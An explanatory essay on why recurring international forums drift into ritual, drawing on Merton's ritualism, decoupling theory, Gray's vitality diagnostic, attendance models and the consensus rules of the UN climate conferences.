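# Why recurring international forums drift into ritual, and what keeps some productive

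## What it means for a forum to become a ritual

Governments cooperate largely through regular meetings. The parties to the UN climate convention meet almost every year, and leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, hold an annual summit. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years, and since 2023 a number of governments have held summits on artificial intelligence. Each of these is a *recurring forum*, a series of meetings of states on one subject, under a treaty or by informal agreement, that the participants expect to continue.

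Some recurring forums keep changing what governments do. In others, officials go on preparing papers and agreeing texts long after the meetings have stopped affecting policy at home, and critics call these forums rituals or talking shops. The charge is hard to test because useful and empty forums look much the same from outside, with delegations, agendas and closing statements. Sociologists have developed concepts that make the charge more precise, and political scientists have tried to count the international organisations that keep meeting without making progress.

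### The main kinds of forum

A *treaty conference* is the regular meeting of all the parties to a treaty, with power under that treaty to make decisions. The UN climate conferences are the best-known case. The climate convention requires a session every year unless the parties decide otherwise, so by default the next meeting takes place whether or not the last one achieved anything.

A *review conference* has a narrower purpose. The parties to a treaty meet at fixed intervals to examine how it is working and try to agree on a document that records their assessment and the next steps. Failing to agree has few legal consequences, since the treaty stays in force and officials can start preparing for the next conference.

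An *informal leaders' summit*, such as the G20 or the AI summits, is not based on a treaty. Heads of government or ministers meet because they find it worthwhile and one of them is willing to host. Their communiqué carries political weight but is not legally binding. Since no charter requires another meeting, a summit series can lapse because no host comes forward, without any decision to end it.

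### Ritualism: keeping the means and dropping the goal

The idea of ritualism comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), in which he tried to explain why some social conditions push people into breaking rules. He separated the goals a culture holds up, such as wealth, from the means it approves for reaching them, such as honest work. A person can accept or give up either one, or replace both with new ones, which gives five "adaptations". The last column below applies these to governments in a forum, but only as an illustration, since Merton wrote about individuals.

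| Adaptation | Goal | Approved means | A government that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | keeps | keeps | negotiates seriously and carries out what it agreed |
| Innovation | keeps | drops | pursues the aim outside the agreed procedure |
| Ritualism | drops | keeps | attends, reports and speaks on time, with no plan to change policy |
| Retreatism | drops | drops | stops taking part |
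| Rebellion | replaces | replaces | tries to found a rival forum with other aims |

In Merton's account, people become ritualists when they have thoroughly absorbed the rules but find the goal out of reach. They give up the goal and keep following the rules, where someone less attached to the rules would cheat. Ritualism therefore comes from blocked ambition and good training, and has little to do with laziness. That fits diplomacy rather well, since officials spend their careers mastering procedure and can often see that a large agreement is not possible.

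Merton also described groups in which activities that began as means to an end become ends in themselves, with the bureaucrat as his example. Members of these groups resist change and become willing to do fewer kinds of things. In a footnote he added that members often keep claiming that the procedure serves its original purpose, and that ritual has gone furthest when nobody bothers to claim this any more. A forum's official justification is therefore weak evidence of whether it has become a ritual, since a ritualised forum may still have an excellent one.

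The legal scholars Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking applied the idea to international law through the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine each other's human rights records. *The regulatory power of the universal periodic review* (Charlesworth and Larking, 2015) quotes the review's official "ultimate aim", which is "to improve the human rights situation in all countries". Charlesworth and Larking explained the procedure in an interview, Allegra's *Charlesworth and Larking discuss their new book* (2015). Each of the 193 member states is reviewed about every four and a half years. The government submits a report, and the UN human rights office adds material from civil society. Other states then question the government and make recommendations in a public session. An outcome document records which recommendations the government supports and which it merely notes,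 and at the next review the government has to account for what it did about those it accepted.

A government can complete all these steps and have no interest in the result. Charlesworth and Larking call this ritualism, following Merton and a later version of his idea by their colleagues John and Valerie Braithwaite. It means accepting the approved means for reaching a regulatory goal while losing all focus on the goal. Charlesworth and Larking told Allegra that in the review, it can mean taking part in the reports and meetings while being indifferent to protecting human rights, or even reluctant to do so. They found all five of Merton's adaptations in states' responses to human rights regulation, with ritualism especially widespread.

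Ritualism in this sense is a behavior of participants, and some governments at a meeting can take part sincerely while others do not. A forum has become a ritual when ritualism prevails among the participants whose agreement matters. How many participants that takes depends on the decision rule. Where one objection can block a text, a few ritualists may be enough to make the forum a ritual.

### Decoupling: a gap between what is adopted and what is done

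Ritualism is hard to diagnose because it concerns purposes, which outsiders cannot observe. A government that accepts a recommendation and does nothing may be indifferent, or it may lack money or have lost a vote in parliament. *Decoupling*, a gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what its members do, is easier to observe.

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt the structures that the surrounding society regards as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the structures help. A firm sets up a safety department partly because a firm without one looks negligent. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why formal structure kept spreading even though field research kept finding that the rules did not govern the work. This did not fit the usual theory that organisations acquire departments,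 plans and rules because these coordinate work efficiently.

This creates a conflict, since what looks proper is often not what the work needs. Meyer and Rowan considered four ways to deal with it. An organisation can refuse the ceremony and lose outside support. It can conform rigidly and shut out the outside world, which soon disappoints everybody. It can admit that the structure does not fit the work, which destroys its legitimacy. Or it can promise reform, which concedes that the present structure is wrong. Decoupling avoids these problems. Managers keep the structure but let the work proceed separately, setting vague goals and inspecting little. In their example, hospitals treat patients but avoid looking at cure rates.

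Decoupled organisations hold together through what Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence. People inside and outside assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and they politely overlook signs that someone isn't. Inspection undermines that assumption, so members keep inspections to a minimum or turn them into a ceremony. Outsiders who could inspect, such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees, often take credentials at face value.

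The argument applies readily to forums. A government gains standing as soon as it signs a communiqué or appoints a special envoy, while the burden of acting on the text falls later and on other ministries. If every signatory is somewhat behind on its promises, none has much to gain from strict checks on the others, so the gap between promises and action can last for years without anybody lying.

In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), a policy brief for the United Nations University, Julia Gray gives the example of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a regional organisation founded in 1973. Its members regularly meet and issue plans and communiqués, but regional leaders have long complained that governments do not carry them out. The secretariat has no enforcement power, and members often send delegates who have no authority to commit their governments.

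Decoupling and ritualism often occur together, but each can occur alone. The CARICOM record is consistent with governments that want integration but lack the machinery for it, which would be decoupling without ritualism. Ritualism can occur without decoupling when a forum has lost its original purpose and its members agree each year only to continue their discussions, because they do what they agreed to do. A high rate of compliance therefore doesn't show that a forum has avoided ritualism.

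### Failure, dormancy and useful ceremony

Members of a ritualistic forum keep meeting, with little open conflict, after they have stopped trying to achieve anything through it. This differs from plain failure, in which members are still trying when the forum breaks down. The West Indian Federation, another of Gray's Caribbean cases, failed in this way. It brought ten territories into a political union in 1958, but they quarrelled over finance, representation and the site of the capital, all of which mattered to them. Jamaica withdrew in 1961, Trinidad and Tobago soon followed, and by 1962 the federation had collapsed.

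Ritualism does not necessarily make a procedure ineffective. Charlesworth and Larking told Allegra that a government that joins a review for appearances' sake still has to account for itself publicly at regular intervals, and that this may change its behaviour whatever its original intentions. They did not estimate how often this happens.

*Useful dormancy* is harder to tell from ritualism, since a dormant forum also meets and decides little. Gray points out that an organisation with minimal operations can preserve legal authority, institutional memory and working contacts at low cost until politics allow it to do more. Her earlier article, *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), gives the example of the Regional Security System in the Caribbean, which has done little since the 1983 invasion of Grenada apart from an occasional military exercise. Gray thought such standby arrangements were more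 common in security than in economic cooperation. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but defenders of any idle forum can use it. It is more convincing when they can name what the meetings preserve and the event that would require it.

Ceremony can be useful. *Introduction*, the opening essay by Authers, Charlesworth and colleagues in a journal issue on ritual and human rights law, describes collective rituals as events that can start or strengthen a community, and as a way of governing that may head off more violent ones. Meyer and Rowan argue that people who publicly display commitment to an organisation's structure also commit themselves to making things work backstage, and they regard the confidence this creates as "in no way fraudulent". They take no position on whether decoupled organisations do better or worse overall. A family photograph of leaders may thus be worth having if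 their officials then find it easier to telephone each other, so the evidence to look for is those calls.

Joanna Depledge uses the term *ossification* for another condition, in which a regime can no longer take in new information or move past old disputes. This can happen while negotiators still care a great deal about the goal.

### Gray's diagnostic, step by step

Gray's 2026 brief offers a method for judging the condition of an organisation from things that an outsider can count. It has five steps.

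1. Treat vitality as a matter of several states instead of alive or dead. *Life* means sustained meetings and outputs. *Stagnation* means that the organisation continues while its outputs are few or falling. *Change* means visible adaptation in outputs, mission or practice. *Decline* means a lasting fall in both activity and engagement, and it can end in death.
2. Choose what to count. Gray uses meetings (summits, ministerials, working groups) and activities, meaning outputs that fit the mandate, such as decisions, reports and monitoring. A court or a development bank would need other measures.
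3. Compare each count with the organisation's own recent past, because bodies differ too much in rhythm for a common yardstick.
4. Put the two trends together on a grid.
5. Ask what is holding the organisation back. Either the members will not authorise anything that matters, or they would, and the staff cannot deliver it. More money does not cure the former condition, and no redesign of the institution can substitute for political will.

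The grid for the fourth step looks like this.

| | Meetings falling | Meetings stable | Meetings rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outputs falling** | decline | stagnation | stagnation or transition |
| **Outputs stable** | stagnation | life | stagnation or transition |
| **Outputs rising** | change | change | life (growth) |

Suppose twelve states hold a forum on pollution in a shared sea. In years 1 to 5 they hold 8 meetings a year and produce 20 outputs a year. In years 6 to 10 they still hold 8 meetings a year, but outputs fall by half, to an average of 10. An analyst would classify this as stagnation, because outputs fell while meetings held steady, and would then look for the constraint. If the scientific staff had drafted new standards that ministers declined to adopt, the constraint would be weak political demand.

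Now suppose that in years 11 to 15 the ministers again meet 8 times and produce 10 outputs. Nothing has changed from the previous five years, so the grid classifies the forum as "life", even though it is as stagnant as before when compared with the first five years. Gray adds that a body whose meetings and outputs both stay flat at a low level is probably stagnating, but the grid does not include the level, and she sets no threshold for "low". A forum that became a ritual long ago can therefore be classified as "life" if it is compared only with its recent past. Anyone applying the method to an old forum should compare it with an early period as well as the recent one.

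Suppose instead that in years 11 to 15 the states drop most of their declarations and start inspecting each other's ports. Outputs rise from 10 to 18 a year, and 14 of the 18 are inspection reports. The forum is changing, because it meets about as often as before but produces 80 per cent more, mostly in a new form.

None of these versions includes any measurement of the sea itself. The states could have issued 20 declarations a year from the start and acted on none of them, and the grid would still have classed the forum as "life". Gray accepts this, writing that her categories describe activity and that judging performance would take separate criteria. The method can therefore detect when a forum's participants have stopped producing things, but not decoupling, where they produce plenty and do nothing about it. This is how CARICOM can be classed as moving between change, life and stagnation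 despite its record on implementation.

### The Marshall Plan body that became the OECD

Gray's most instructive case is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), which the United States created in 1948 to administer the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe after the war. In the early years, member states met often, divided up the aid, monitored each other's recovery and coordinated economic policy. The OEEC counted as alive under Gray's scheme in this period because it both met often and produced a lot.

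As the aid wound down in the middle and late 1950s, the OEEC lost its central purpose and stagnated. Members kept meeting regularly, but their outputs became fewer and less important. Their main attempt to find a new task, by negotiating a European free trade area, ended without agreement. In 1961 the members turned the body into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and gave it new work: collecting data, reviewing countries' policies, and coordinating economic policy and development aid. Gray interprets this as change, and considers the organisation alive in the steady period that followed. In her view, the years of unproductive meetings had preserved a place where governments could renegotiate the organisation's purpose.

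The case is good evidence that a stagnant organisation need not die. It is weak evidence of how often one recovers, since Gray chose it as an illustration, and an organisation that faded away would have illustrated a different outcome. An observer in 1958 would have seen regular meetings and falling output, after a large negotiation had failed or was failing, and could not have known that a new mandate would come three years later. Gray advises following ambiguous cases over several periods, which is sensible but slow for a government deciding whether to send a delegation next spring. The OEEC also recovered because its members found a new purpose for a working institution, rather than reviving the Marshall Plan.

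### How common are organisations that only go on meeting?

The best available figures come from Gray's 2018 article. She studied seventy international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed at least at free trade among their members. She counted an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook of international organisations omitted it or listed it as inactive. For the others, she used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a shared language or border. She classed an organisation as alive if its members met and traded at least as much as predicted, and as a "zombie" if they met but traded less.

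Gray classed about 52 per cent as alive, nearly 38 per cent as zombies and about 10 per cent as dead. She coded each organisation afresh every year, so the shares pool many organisations over many years, and an organisation could move between categories. The Mano River Union in West Africa went from dead to zombie when its members began meeting more often in 1992 without trading more. The Arab Maghreb Union's members stopped convening in 1994 after Libya refused its turn in the rotating presidency. The union went from zombie to alive in 2013, after their first full meeting in eighteen years. Gray's scores agreed closely with three other scholarly ratings of such organisations. Her main explanation is that an able and independent secretariat, made up of permanent staff, keeps an organisation alive.

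Trade is only a rough measure of whether an organisation is serving its purpose. Members may trade less than predicted because of a war or some other obstacle that no secretariat could remove. They may trade more because of a separate agreement, and Gray says that the measure cannot be used to attribute an increase to any one organisation. It also misses organisations that have taken on other work. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975 to integrate its members' economies, never liberalised trade much. From 1990 it turned to security, and its peacekeeping arrangements gained a reputation as the most effective in Africa.

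The figure for outright endings is higher. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, cite a count in which 218 of the 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist. This is consistent with Gray's 10 per cent, because it adds up endings across every subject over two centuries and two world wars, whereas Gray's share describes the average year in a more recent sample. Many of the 218 also had successors or merged into another body. Such a count would record the OEEC as ending in 1961, although its members continued to meet. Debre and Dijkstra therefore prefer to separate death from replacement and integration. In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, they found that only twenty-one major organisations had died since 1815, a much lower rate than among minor ones.

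These numbers suggest that a body that has stopped making progress will often keep meeting. In Gray's sample, zombies outnumbered the dead by almost four to one. This pattern may not hold for summits, because her starting list included only bodies with a secretariat or headquarters. The G20 has neither, and neither does a series of AI summits that moves from one host to the next. Such a series may be cheaper to keep going than a zombie organisation because it has no salaries or building to pay for. But it also has no staff with a reason to save it, so it may be easier to end. No comparable count of summit series exists to show which effect is larger.

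## Why governments keep attending when little is decided

A government that expects nothing from a meeting can still have good reason to send a delegation. Sending a few officials with a prepared speech takes little money or effort, while staying away attracts attention and may offend the host. Making a new commitment is much harder than either, because somebody at home has to pay for it or change what they do. These differences are enough to explain how a forum can stay well attended long after its members have stopped making commitments.

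### A simple model of attendance and commitment

In a simple illustrative model, a government attends a forum if staying away would lose it more in goodwill and influence than a delegation would cost. It makes a new commitment only if its own gain would exceed what it gives up by acting. The decision to attend therefore does not depend on what the meeting achieves.

In a hypothetical example, ten governments each lose 1 by sending a delegation, lose 3 by staying away, and gain 8 from a new commitment. Acting on the step discussed at the first meeting would impose a burden of 3 on the keenest government, 4 on the next, and so on up to 12 on the most reluctant. Each later meeting takes up a harder step, which adds 2 to every government's burden.

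| Meeting | Cost of acting, lowest to highest | Governments attending | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 12 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 to 14 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 to 16 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 to 18 | 10 | 0 |

By the fourth meeting, each government loses 1 by attending and gains nothing, so all ten would be better off if the series ended. But no government wants to be the only one absent, because it would then lose 3.

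Staying away also does a government more harm when more of the others attend, because its absence is more noticeable. Suppose that each of ten governments loses 1 point by attending, while one that stays away loses a third of a point for every other government that attends. If one government leaves, each of the remaining nine would still lose 2.7 points by following it. Six of the ten would have to leave before the other four had no reason to come. Attendance can therefore stay high for years and then collapse quickly, so attendance figures give little warning.

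Governments may also fail to do worthwhile things. Suppose each commitment at the fourth meeting would bring 2 to every other government, besides the 8 for the government that makes it. If all ten committed, each would receive 26, which is more than the burden on even the most reluctant. But any one of them would do better by letting the other nine act, since it would lose 8 and avoid a burden of at least 9. All ten reason this way, so none commits. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

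The World Trade Organization roughly fits this pattern. Debre and Dijkstra (2023) point out in *Are international organisations in decline?* that its membership has grown while its place in world politics has shrunk since the breakdown of the Doha Round, its main attempt at a new global trade deal. They found that international organisations in general have mostly kept or increased their members, staff and output since 1945. But national leaders' mentions of them in annual speeches to the UN General Assembly peaked in 1996 and have declined since. Speeches are only a rough measure of attention, but the decline is consistent with governments keeping their memberships while caring less about them.

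### Who gains from the meeting itself

In the model, a government is a single decision-maker, but some of the people involved gain from the meeting whatever it decides. A host wants prestige, which depends heavily on who attends, so it may soften a text to keep important guests from staying away. Leaders want a success to announce, and a vague communiqué is usually enough. Campaigners and companies come to meet journalists, clients and allies at the fair around the talks. Their presence gives ministers other reasons to travel and makes a minister's absence more visible. These incentives strengthen the case for attending without making it easier to act.

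Officials have a more lasting stake, since their posts may depend on the process. According to *The Death of Major International Organizations*, they look for new tasks when an organisation's original purpose fades, and they resist reform or closure when critics attack its performance. Sympathetic governments usually help them. The UN's secretaries-general and their staff, for example, helped to make peacekeeping a core task, although the UN Charter had not provided for it. Governments often tolerate a body that performs badly because a replacement would be expensive and might be no better.

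ECAEF's *Will international organizations survive?*, an opinion piece from a foundation devoted to Austrian economics, gives a harsher account. It attributes the survival of these bodies partly to weak political leaders, who leave regulatory agreements to officials with dense personal networks and value having an outside body to blame. This is a hypothesis about motives, which are hard to measure, and officials who have spent twenty years on a negotiation may also believe in it.

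### Does good compliance mean that a forum works?

Defenders of a forum can often reply that its members keep their promises. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes found that states generally comply with their agreements, with little enforcement. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous texts, weak administrative capacity, or social and economic changes outside a government's control. They therefore favoured better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and more transparency over punishment. Their critics named this approach the managerial school.

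In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but disputed what it meant, because states choose which treaties to sign and seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. They gave the example of a school board member who hears equally few mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and at fifteen in a district that has not. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras with less rehearsal may have chosen easier pieces.

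The *depth* of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, corresponds to the difficulty of the music. Downs and colleagues modelled two states that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent and agree to cut it. If one cheats, the other punishes it by suspending the agreement for a number of periods. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The ten governments above face the same problem. Making the most reluctant government commit would take a penalty of more than 10 at the fourth meeting and more than 12 at the fifth.

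Downs and colleagues first looked for evidence in arms control. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number. The second allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides were already planning. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. In trade, where cooperation did deepen, enforcement also became stronger. Either party to a dispute could block a ruling under the old trade agreement, whereas the WTO adopts rulings and authorises retaliation unless every member objects.

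There are good replies to parts of this argument. Some deep agreements, such as the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was disappearing at the time, so comparing the treaty with earlier Soviet behaviour exaggerates how much it changed. They may be right, but this answer makes their thesis harder to refute, because any apparently deep treaty can look shallow under a different guess about what would have happened without it. They admit that such estimates are crude.

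The managerial school also argues against punishment because retaliation is costly, often hurts states that have complied, and can set off further retaliation. Chayes and Chayes argued that a high chance of discovery discourages cheating by itself because it reduces the expected gain. Downs and colleagues infer from the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, an unusually ambitious limit on warships, that detection deters only when some reaction follows. Japan and Italy built cruisers 20 per cent larger than they had announced, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about those it suspected.

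The trade evidence does not show which came first. Governments that already wanted more open markets may have been willing to accept both deeper cuts and stricter enforcement. It is much clearer that a high compliance rate cannot show that a forum is changing anything. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) likewise treats compliance and effectiveness as separate. A demanding rule that states partly break can achieve more than an easy one that they all keep. Anyone judging a forum by its record therefore has to ask what its members would have done without it (the question of additionality).

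### When governments do leave

Few governments walk out of a forum, even a useless one. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) counts close to 500 exits, including suspensions, across 198 states and 534 organisations since 1914. A later policy brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), puts voluntary withdrawals at 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, with no upward trend. Governments carried out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave.

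*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) notes that governments rarely leave an organisation because it has stopped serving its purpose. The typical government that leaves wants different policies from the other members and is often losing power relative to them. It has already tried votes, funding and ordinary diplomacy, and withdraws as a last attempt to force a change. A forum is therefore more likely to lose a member over a policy dispute than because its meetings have become unproductive.

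Leaving also damages a country's standing. In their 2025 book, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that after an exit, firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade the country, and other states are less likely to sign treaties with it. It also becomes less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. This is the best evidence that staying away is worse for a government than sending a delegation, but it comes from formal organisations with a treaty and a secretariat. Missing a summit presumably does less harm, and a powerful state may hardly be affected, as when the United States boycotted the G20 summit of 2025.

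The American plan of January 2026 to leave 66 international bodies fits this reading. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and the list included only a handful of them, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. About half of the 66 were UN bodies, and most of the rest were looser forums, coalitions and funds. The list did not include the UN itself or the World Bank, where American influence is greatest.

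Withdrawing, or threatening to, sometimes brings reform. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs for itself and stayed. It announced its departure from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 1983 and returned in 2003, after the agency had cut its budget and changed its hiring rules. Washington was also seeking support for the Iraq war, so the reforms were only part of the reason. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, but the United States did not return.

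Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawal alone rarely leads to deep change. Their 2026 brief finds that about half of the states that withdraw eventually return, while their 2024 article puts the share at 40 per cent. In most of the successful cases, one state had a specific grievance that the others could satisfy, so withdrawal offers little help to a forum whose members are all content to decide nothing.

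Departures do not usually kill an organisation either. Of the 51 bodies that an economically powerful member left, 44 survived. The 2024 article even finds that such departures go with longer survival, but its estimate implies almost no risk of death in the following year. A statistical model of this kind produces that result when a small group happens to contain no deaths, so it is weak evidence that losing a powerful member helps. Losing a founding member did raise the risk. One exit seldom prompts others, although eight states followed Britain out of UNIDO between 2012 and 2017. Both findings are compatible with the model in which members stay until enough others, or one important enough member, have left.

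### The case for keeping a quiet forum

The strongest defence of a forum that decides little is useful dormancy, the idea that it keeps authority and contacts in reserve. Its membership and rules of procedure are already settled, so governments can use it quickly in an emergency, as they did with the G20 in the 2008 financial crisis. Similarly, NATO's members kept its command structure after the Cold War and later used it for crisis management, which was not the alliance's original job.

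Whether a quiet forum is worth keeping in case of a crisis depends on how likely the crisis is and how much the forum would add. If the forum costs its ten members 10 a year in total, and the chance that they will need it in any year is 5 per cent, it has to be worth more than 200 in a crisis to justify its cost, counting only the value that embassies, telephone calls and other organisations could not supply. A small meeting about a dangerous subject may well be worth its cost, but a large annual summit on a subject where emergencies are rare probably isn't.

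Famous cases of a forum helping in a crisis also make keeping forums going look more valuable than it is, because people tend to forget the forums kept ready for crises that never came. Governments also don't always use what they have preserved. They dissolved both the League of Nations and the International Refugee Organization, although they could have kept the staff and experience of each. NATO had a permanent command structure that could be put to new use, but a summit series that moves from host to host preserves much less that governments can reuse.

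Gray suggests that policymakers ask whether continued meetings reflect a hidden value for coordination or mere inertia, and notes that the rank and composition of delegations may be more informative than the number of meetings. Contact between experienced officials who can commit their governments is worth keeping, but little is preserved when the delegates are junior officials who keep changing and read out statements. It would also help to know what happens between meetings, for instance whether officials rehearse an emergency together. The answer may differ within one organisation. Leaders' declarations in the Caribbean Community often come to nothing, but some of the community's specialised agencies, in fields such as public health and disaster management, have clearer mandates and work better than the community as a whole.

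Conflict can be a sign that a forum matters. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), an interview about their book, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that exits may show an organisation's importance, because leaving would be useless as a bargaining tactic if nobody lost anything by it. Members could also test a forum easily by skipping one session. If governments then complain about a particular thing they could not do, the meetings were serving a purpose. The most telling evidence comes from a crisis in the forum's own field. If governments call an emergency session or use the forum's procedures, the years of quiet meetings preserved something they wanted, but if they set up a new group or work through another body, the meetings preserved little of use to them.

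## Consensus rules and agendas that only grow: the climate conferences

Tens of thousands of people attend the UN climate conferences, and negotiators argue through the night over single words, so few of them are ritualists in Merton's sense. Yet the parties find it hard to decide anything contentious, partly because they need consensus to act and most of the business they fail to finish comes back the next year.

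### How the parties decide

The conference of the parties, or COP, brings together the 197 states and the European Union that belong to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992. The same delegates govern two later treaties, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, each with its own agenda. Officials in two subsidiary bodies do most of the technical work in the first week. They hand whatever they cannot settle to the presidency (the government running the meeting), and ministers arrive to deal with it. At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, the handover came at one in the morning on 15 November 2026. *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks* (Kung, 2026) lists emissions cuts, adaptation and help for workers in declining industries among the unresolved items.

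The convention required the parties to adopt rules of procedure at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995. They accepted most of the draft but could not agree on rule 42, on voting. Many governments wanted a two-thirds majority to settle matters when efforts at consensus failed, while oil exporters wanted to keep consensus for substantive decisions. The parties never resolved the dispute, so every conference since has applied the draft rules without the voting rule. Librizzi and Pulgar-Vidal (2026), in *Climate Negotiations Need a Floor for Progress*, point out that there is therefore no agreed way to vote on most substantive decisions when consensus fails. The parties cannot easily vote to adopt the missing rule, because that would itself take consensus.

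Consensus is weaker than unanimity. A decision passes if nobody formally objects, so a government can dislike a text and stay silent. The conference president judges whether consensus exists and so has some discretion. In Cancún in 2010 the Mexican president adopted a package over Bolivia's objection, and in Doha in 2012 the Qatari president overrode Russia's. In response, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine refused in June 2013 to accept the agenda of one subsidiary body, which then did no formal work for the whole two-week session.

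### One item and its fourteen years

Russia followed up its complaint in 2013 by proposing a separate agenda item, "decision-making in the UNFCCC process". Successive conferences discussed it without a result, and the parties tried again in Antalya.

The *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, which reports daily from UN environmental talks, covered a consultation on the subject on 12 November. Goodfellow (2026) reproduces its account in *The COP we need*, a blog that campaigns for voting reform. Tuvalu asked for a substantive discussion, including the effects of different voting options, and suggested a working group. Monaco supported the idea and the Arab Group opposed it, insisting that consensus was the only way forward. Both the Arab Group and the EU were willing to consider a procedural proposal from the presidency, though the EU wanted to be free to reopen the discussion at any time.

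The parties had agreed on nothing by the closing session, so draft rule 16 applied. Under that rule, an unfinished item "shall be included automatically in the agenda of the next ordinary session" unless the conference decides otherwise, as Chatterjee and Kung (2026) explain in *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. Dropping the item would have required a decision by consensus, so it will return at COP32 in Ethiopia in November 2027, fourteen years after Russia proposed it.

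Other items survive without any discussion. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention to let the parties vote as a last resort. They chose an amendment because the convention allows amendments to pass by a three-quarters vote, although these bind only the states that ratify them. On the opening day in Antalya, the parties placed the proposal "in abeyance", neither discussing nor deleting it. Items tend to end up in abeyance under consensus because supporters can prevent deletion and opponents can prevent discussion.

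Suppose that each annual conference receives ten new items, finishes eight, and carries over two that some party blocks permanently. The tenth conference then opens with 28 items, including 18 old disputes, and the thirtieth opens with 68, including 58 old disputes. The delegates still finish eight items a year, so the conference would qualify as alive on Gray's grid, which is based on counts of meetings and outputs.

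Carbon Brief's *COP31 draft text update 12 November* (2026), from a specialist climate news service, counted more than 100 agenda items at the start of the Antalya talks. By the fourth day, the parties had postponed or deferred 11, had draft texts on 44 and had nothing on paper for 48. The count covers all the treaties and bodies together, and many of the items are routine, such as yearly reports and budgets. The agenda can shrink, because the parties do finish items. But a successful negotiation often adds to it, because it usually produces a work programme or a committee that has to report back. For example, Switzerland's proposal in Antalya for a permanent committee on cutting emissions would have come with a permanent agenda item.

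Governments fight over new agenda items because an item is hard to remove once it has been added. When several parties proposed additions at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, the presidency avoided a dispute by holding separate consultations on four of them, according to *The global mutirao COP30 outcomes and key takeaways*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

### Depledge's account of ossification

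Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher, described much of this in *The Opposite of Learning* (2006), which contrasted regimes that learn with ossifying ones, in which negotiators stop learning and lose trust in each other. She thought the climate regime was ossifying. In a shorter article for officials, *Averting Ossification in MEAs* (2006), she set out the signs of ossification in multilateral environmental agreements (MEAs). Negotiators postpone substantive decisions, agree to disagree, repeat old text because they cannot approve anything new, and rehearse the same controversies over longstanding agenda items. She also described items that sat in abeyance year after year.

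She named seven "dragging forces": the institutionalised divide between north and south, the complexity of the process, fragile conditions for communication, onerous decision-making rules, obstruction by some parties, the absence of the United States and weak implementation. In her shorter article she adds two explanations. Early negotiators settle the easy questions and leave hard or ambiguous ones for later, so a mature regime faces the worst of them all at once, much as the ten governments in the model of attendance faced a harder step at each meeting. Continuous negotiation may also have produced a cohort of officials, close to Merton's ritualists, who act in good faith but have come to care more about smooth procedure than about results.

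Depledge's remedies were modest, because she thought that changing the decision rules would be politically very difficult. They were:

- to create informal settings where delegates can explain themselves without bargaining, as the International North Sea Conferences did for the stalled talks on dumping waste in the late 1980s;
- to bring in outsiders, including businesses, academics and independent reviewers;
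- to drop debates that go in circles, or restate them in new words;
- to set priorities and reorganise the agenda, which the climate parties had resisted;
- to involve ministers earlier, and officials from economic and planning ministries.

Her example of new words came from the Kyoto talks, where some negotiators proposed letting rich countries earn credit for cutting emissions abroad. The proposal's name, "joint implementation", was so contentious that it blocked discussion of the idea. Negotiators revived much of the idea as the "clean development mechanism" and adopted it. She also suggested that a period of ossification might be natural, giving governments time to catch up with what they had already agreed.

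### Did Paris prove her wrong?

In 2006, Depledge wrote that formal discussion of new commitments for developing countries was almost taboo. But the regime could still change. In 2015, all the parties adopted the Paris Agreement, under which every country submits its own climate plan and updates it every five years.

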